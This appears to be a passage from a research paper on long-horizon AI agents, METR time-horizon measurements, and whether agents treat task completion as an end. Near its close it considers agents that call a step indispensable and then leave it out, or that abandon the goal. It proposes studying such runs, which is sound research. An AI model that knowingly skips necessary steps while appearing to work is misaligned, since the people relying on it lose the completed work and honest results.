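The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The best recent agents can carry out assigned tasks with a great many steps. METR measures this ability with a *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, compared with 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

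Completing a week's work requires a long series of steps, often including some that the instructions don't mention. An agent that regularly neglected them could not finish. This makes it more plausible, at least on an interpretationist view, that these agents have completing the task as an end. It also makes it unlikely that, on tasks of this kind, they often fail to take means they know to be necessary.

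Most of the evidence comes from tasks with a clear test of success, but METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures suggest that the agents had poor beliefs about which means would serve the goal, rather than that they knew what was necessary and left it out.

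Time horizons are also not a direct measure of reliability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent working at its 50 per cent horizon fails half the time, and we can't tell from its success rate whether it failed because it lacked an ability, misjudged what was necessary or abandoned the goal. Researchers looking for means-end incoherence would do better to choose tasks that an agent almost always completes, and examine the rare runs in which it calls a step indispensable and then leaves it out.
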